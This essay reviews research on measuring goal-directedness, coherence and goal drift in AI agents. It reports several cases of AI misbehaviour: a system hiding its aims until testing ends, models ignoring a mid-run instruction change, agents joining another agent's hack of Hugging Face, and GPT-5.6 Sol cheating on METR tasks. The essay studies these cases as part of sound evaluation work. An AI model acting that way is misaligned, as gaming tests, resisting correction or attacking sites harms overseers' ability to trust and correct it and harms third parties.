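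They defended the rest. A later reply pointed out that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of the paper's three comparisons. But those two are the opinion survey and the miniature optimisers. The third used real language models and gave a mixed result, so the critic is right about model size.

The reply also argued that rare, inconsistent failures are better than rare, consistent ones because they are less likely to add up to a plan. A commenter gave a related reason to take the measure seriously. If a system's skills carry over to new situations but its intended goal doesn't, it should fail consistently, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. A high share of variance is therefore some evidence against this kind of failure. But a system hiding its aims might behave as its testers wanted until the test was over, and the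 measure would then miss its real goal.

### A different property from the axioms

Error-incoherence does not measure how far an agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the correct outcome is staying in Berkeley, and the taxi passenger pays for the same circular trip every time. All of her error is then bias, so her error-incoherence is zero, even though her preferences are a standard example of incoherence.

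Conversely, an expected utility maximiser can have high error-incoherence. If it is indifferent between two wrong answers, it may choose between them at random without violating any axiom. Choosing at random can be the best policy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any predictable player.

The measure also excludes successes. If a system nearly always achieves what its developers intended, its behaviour looks very much like the pursuit of one goal, even if its few errors are entirely random. The paper therefore describes what failures look like on long tasks, but we need a different test to find out whether the rest of an agent's behaviour fits a goal.

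### Looking for a goal

One approach is to propose a goal and measure how well it predicts the agent's choices. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a measure of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues, using the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching the cheese if it always turns towards the cheese when that is the only best turn, and the minimum score if it turns at random.

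An agent can pursue a goal and still score poorly because it lacks ability, as when a mouse wants the cheese but keeps getting lost. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure an agent's abilities separately, then assess how fully it uses them for the task. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

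The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the goal rather than to accidental features of the map.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another test, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

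Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress, and that this association competed with its instructions. If the model's only goal had been to reach the square by the shortest route, the key should have had no effect. A utility function that also gave some value to keys would fit the behaviour better, but someone would have to think of including keys in it.

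They then trained small networks to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The networks identified up to about 75% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's mistakes might therefore come from errors in its internal map rather than from weak pursuit of the goal.

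This figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The model has only four possible moves, and sometimes two are equally good, so even a random move would often match the reconstructed map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity in a single layer at the positions they had been reading, the model's behaviour didn't change, so they haven't shown that it was using the reconstructed map.

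The small networks could also detect some of the model's plans. Before the model began to reason, they predicted all five of its next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After it had reasoned, they predicted its next move much better but were worse at predicting five moves in a row. The model represented some of its route, but it seems to have planned mainly a few steps ahead.

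### Whose description?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse in a maze might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want the cheese now or be content to get it tomorrow. All of these goals could predict the same path through the maze. Adding more mice makes goal-directedness even harder to measure, because one mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the others will do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

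According to Levine, if we know an agent's goal, we can work out a lot about its beliefs by changing its surroundings and watching how it responds. But if we know neither its goal nor its beliefs, many combinations of the two fit its behaviour equally well, as with the taxi passenger.

Some descriptions are still better than others. Levine imagines rewiring a thermostat so that it controls an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. The description "it keeps the room at 20°C" was accurate only while the wiring stayed the same. A person who wanted a warm room would notice and switch the air conditioner off. Observers have to choose which changes to try, but whether the agent still reaches the goal after a given change is a matter of fact. The useless key was a test of this kind.

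### Holding on to a goal

A grid task takes at most a few dozen moves, but agents now work on much longer tasks. "Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective as it works.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models' instructions were to maximise profit, but they also faced pressure from messages and news to reduce emissions instead. Drift was essentially the share of the money in the wrong stocks, so a fund with $70 of its $100 in profitable stocks and $30 in green ones had a drift of 0.3. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift.

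When Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the settings they tested. In another version, they instructed the agent to minimise emissions first and switch to profit later. Most of the models began spending new money on profitable stocks at the right time, but some never sold the green stocks they already held.

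Menon and colleagues also rewrote the instructions halfway through a run to replace profit with emissions as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting switched to the new goal. The first two models pursued one goal steadily, but it was no longer the goal in their instructions. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct.

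The newer models keep to a goal better than GPT-4o-mini did, but which goal they keep to depends heavily on the text in front of them. Levine gives a more dramatic case, the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, without any human having given it to them. They kept to the goal steadily enough to carry out the attack. But a goal picked up from a message is not much like the fixed utility function that the coherence argument leads us to expect.

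Drift can also have more than one cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes agents that have lost the goal from agents that still have it but have lost track of what it refers to. An agent asked to repair one database might forget about the repair, or carefully repair a different database. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up gradually from actions that each look reasonable, so observers may not notice either problem until late.

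### Longer tasks and steadier agents

The usual measure of how long a task an AI system can handle is its time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks the system completes about half the time. According to Levine, the time horizon on a set of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026.

Such an increase requires agents to fail less often. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of failing in each hour is 50% if its horizon is one hour, and about 4% if its horizon is sixteen hours. Agents that regularly undid their own work or forgot what they were doing could not have improved this much.

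Agents remain less reliable than this might suggest. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of their scores measures how consistently an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the score is $(2p-1)^2$, so agents that succeed 90% or 10% of the time both score 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. Error-incoherence, oddly, gives the first two agents opposite scores.

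But Rabanser and colleagues also count an agent as less consistent if it takes different actions on different attempts. An agent pursuing one goal might do that too, just as a driver may take a different route home each day. Different results are better evidence of unsteadiness than different actions, unless some of the actions are worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates whether agents fail on some attempts at a clearly specified task because they happen to choose a fragile plan.

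Agents have done even worse on open-ended work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent carried out AI research projects from start to finish. It beat the best existing method on the main task in only 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It could often start a project but seldom finished one. These results are from February, so they may well understate what current agents can do.

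Time horizons have also become difficult to measure. METR (2026), which estimates them, expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take sixteen hours or more, so the collection provides little evidence about agents that work for days.

In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The cheating looks like a lapse if we assume the model was trying to do the tasks as intended, but like steady pursuit of its goal if we assume it was trying to get a passing score.

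Hägele and colleagues allow for this case. They distinguish bias caused by missing the training objective from bias caused by an objective that differs from what the developers wanted. They expect the first kind to shrink along with the variance as models become more capable. If the objective was badly specified, the second kind would remain, and most of the errors would then be consistent.
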